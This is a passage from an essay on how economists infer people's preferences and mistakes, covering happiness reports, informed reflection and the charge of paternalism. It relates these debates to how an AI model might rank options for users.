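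The objection does not apply to every claim about mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept that households that pay more than necessary for the same electricity are probably making a mistake, because prices rank the offers objectively. The same goes for the woman betting on a fair coin. Joe's case is different because no fact ranks the cake and the fruit. If he has no stable preference between them, a model can predict his lunches perfectly but has no preference to recover.

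Christiano considers a similar possibility, and thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of what a person wants "wasn't well defined" than to answer it. Bernheim also leans towards the view that people construct their preferences as they choose or answer, so he accepts a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. The objection applies more strongly to methods that rank every pair.

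### Relying on reflection or on what people say

Some philosophers identify a person's welfare with what they would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. As the case of Bob showed, somebody still has to decide which conditions count as thinking clearly. Even calm people can be badly informed about what they will want later. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment by Giordano and colleagues in which heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were craving one, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. Even experienced addicts seem to forget how strong their cravings are.

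This doesn't show that decisions made during a craving are wise. The calm addicts may have misjudged how much they would want the dose and still been right that taking it was bad for them. Informed reflection is a much safer standard when a decision depends on facts, such as which of two plans covers a particular doctor. It also gets some support from experiments in which people revise choices that break their own rules.

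Bernheim objects to asking people how they feel, which seems more direct, because the answer depends on the words in the question. At a party, Norma says wine would make her happier than soda, but she takes soda because she has to drive home. Her answer is honest, but the question is narrow. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, though such ratings were common for past moments. People seem reluctant to admit they are unhappy now.

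People can also change how they use a happiness scale. Those who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse it. Bernheim suspects that they have adjusted what they mean by a typical score. He would still use such answers as evidence of what people would choose if they understood their options, but not as direct measurements of welfare.

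Kőszegi and Rabin are more willing to use happiness data directly, and give an example from tobacco policy. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) found that people likely to smoke were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes. Perhaps smoking is a mistake, or perhaps these people choose rationally but are better off with less temptation. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that a government deciding on the tax doesn't need to know which explanation is right. However, it must be able to trust the reports of happiness and be sure that the taxes caused the difference in happiness.

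### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Each approach needs a standard for what counts as a mistake, and the approaches differ in who sets that standard.

| Approach | What counts as a mistake | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring beliefs from bets | Acting on a false belief about chances or one's own behaviour | The analyst, who assumes that people want more money |
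| Unambiguous choice | Misreading the options, and choosing differently when reading them correctly | The analyst, using evidence of what the person understood |
| Modelling the choice process | A choice that the model attributes to a distortion | Whoever interprets the model |
| Denying the inner agent | Losing out by an objective measure, such as price | Facts where they exist, and otherwise nobody |
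| Reflection | A choice that the person would reverse after informed thought | The person, under conditions that somebody else selects |
| Asking | A choice that conflicts with what the person says | The person, in answer to somebody else's question |

Thoma (2020) explains why promising to respect people's own interests isn't enough. An opponent of paternalism can accept that promise and still not know which of a person's attitudes make up those interests. The hasty person at the screen, for example, has both an urge to take the top option and a liking for B.

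Kőszegi and Rabin answer that their method infers a person's values from that person's own behaviour and usually rules out no option in advance. They add that economists who refuse to consider mistakes are paternalistic too, since they impose one view of human nature on everybody. This is a fair reply to economists who recommend policies while assuming perfect rationality, but a weaker one to someone who wants to be left alone. Kőszegi and Rabin also warn that a policy designed to correct one mistake may harm people who make a different one.

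Bernheim and Rangel have the most direct answer, because their ranking overrules a choice only if the analyst has grounds to exclude it from G. Under Bernheim's standard, the grounds are usually a misunderstanding that the person can often confirm. He predicts that a tourist in London who looks the wrong way and steps in front of a bus will thank whoever pulls him back. Bernheim also argues that research has never shown people to be wrong about what they ultimately care about, only about how to get it. If the person understood the options, the analyst has no better authority than that person's choice.

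Other critics criticise the standard of rationality itself. According to *Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality* (2025), Rizzo and Whitman argue that the consistency rules shared by traditional and behavioural economists are too narrow. If they are right, an inconsistent choice isn't by itself evidence of a mistake. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* rejects the charge that judging welfare by informed preferences commits economists to unjustified interference. The two positions are partly compatible, because one can believe that people would want something different if they knew more and still think that nobody should force it on them.

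Sugden's alternative is to judge policies by the opportunities they give people, whatever people then do with them. This suits a government deciding which products to allow, but it is less useful to an assistant that has to put something at the top of a list. The assistant could explain the options and let the user choose, which is usually the best response to a factual mistake, but the order of the options may still sway a user who understands them.

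One reader of Christiano's essay suggested that an assistant unsure of what somebody wants should protect their ability to act for themselves, even if that means satisfying their other preferences less well. This is a sensible default when a wrong guess would be hard to reverse. It too relies on an assumption about what is good for people, namely that more options make them better off. The dieter who would be happier with no candy in the house is an exception.
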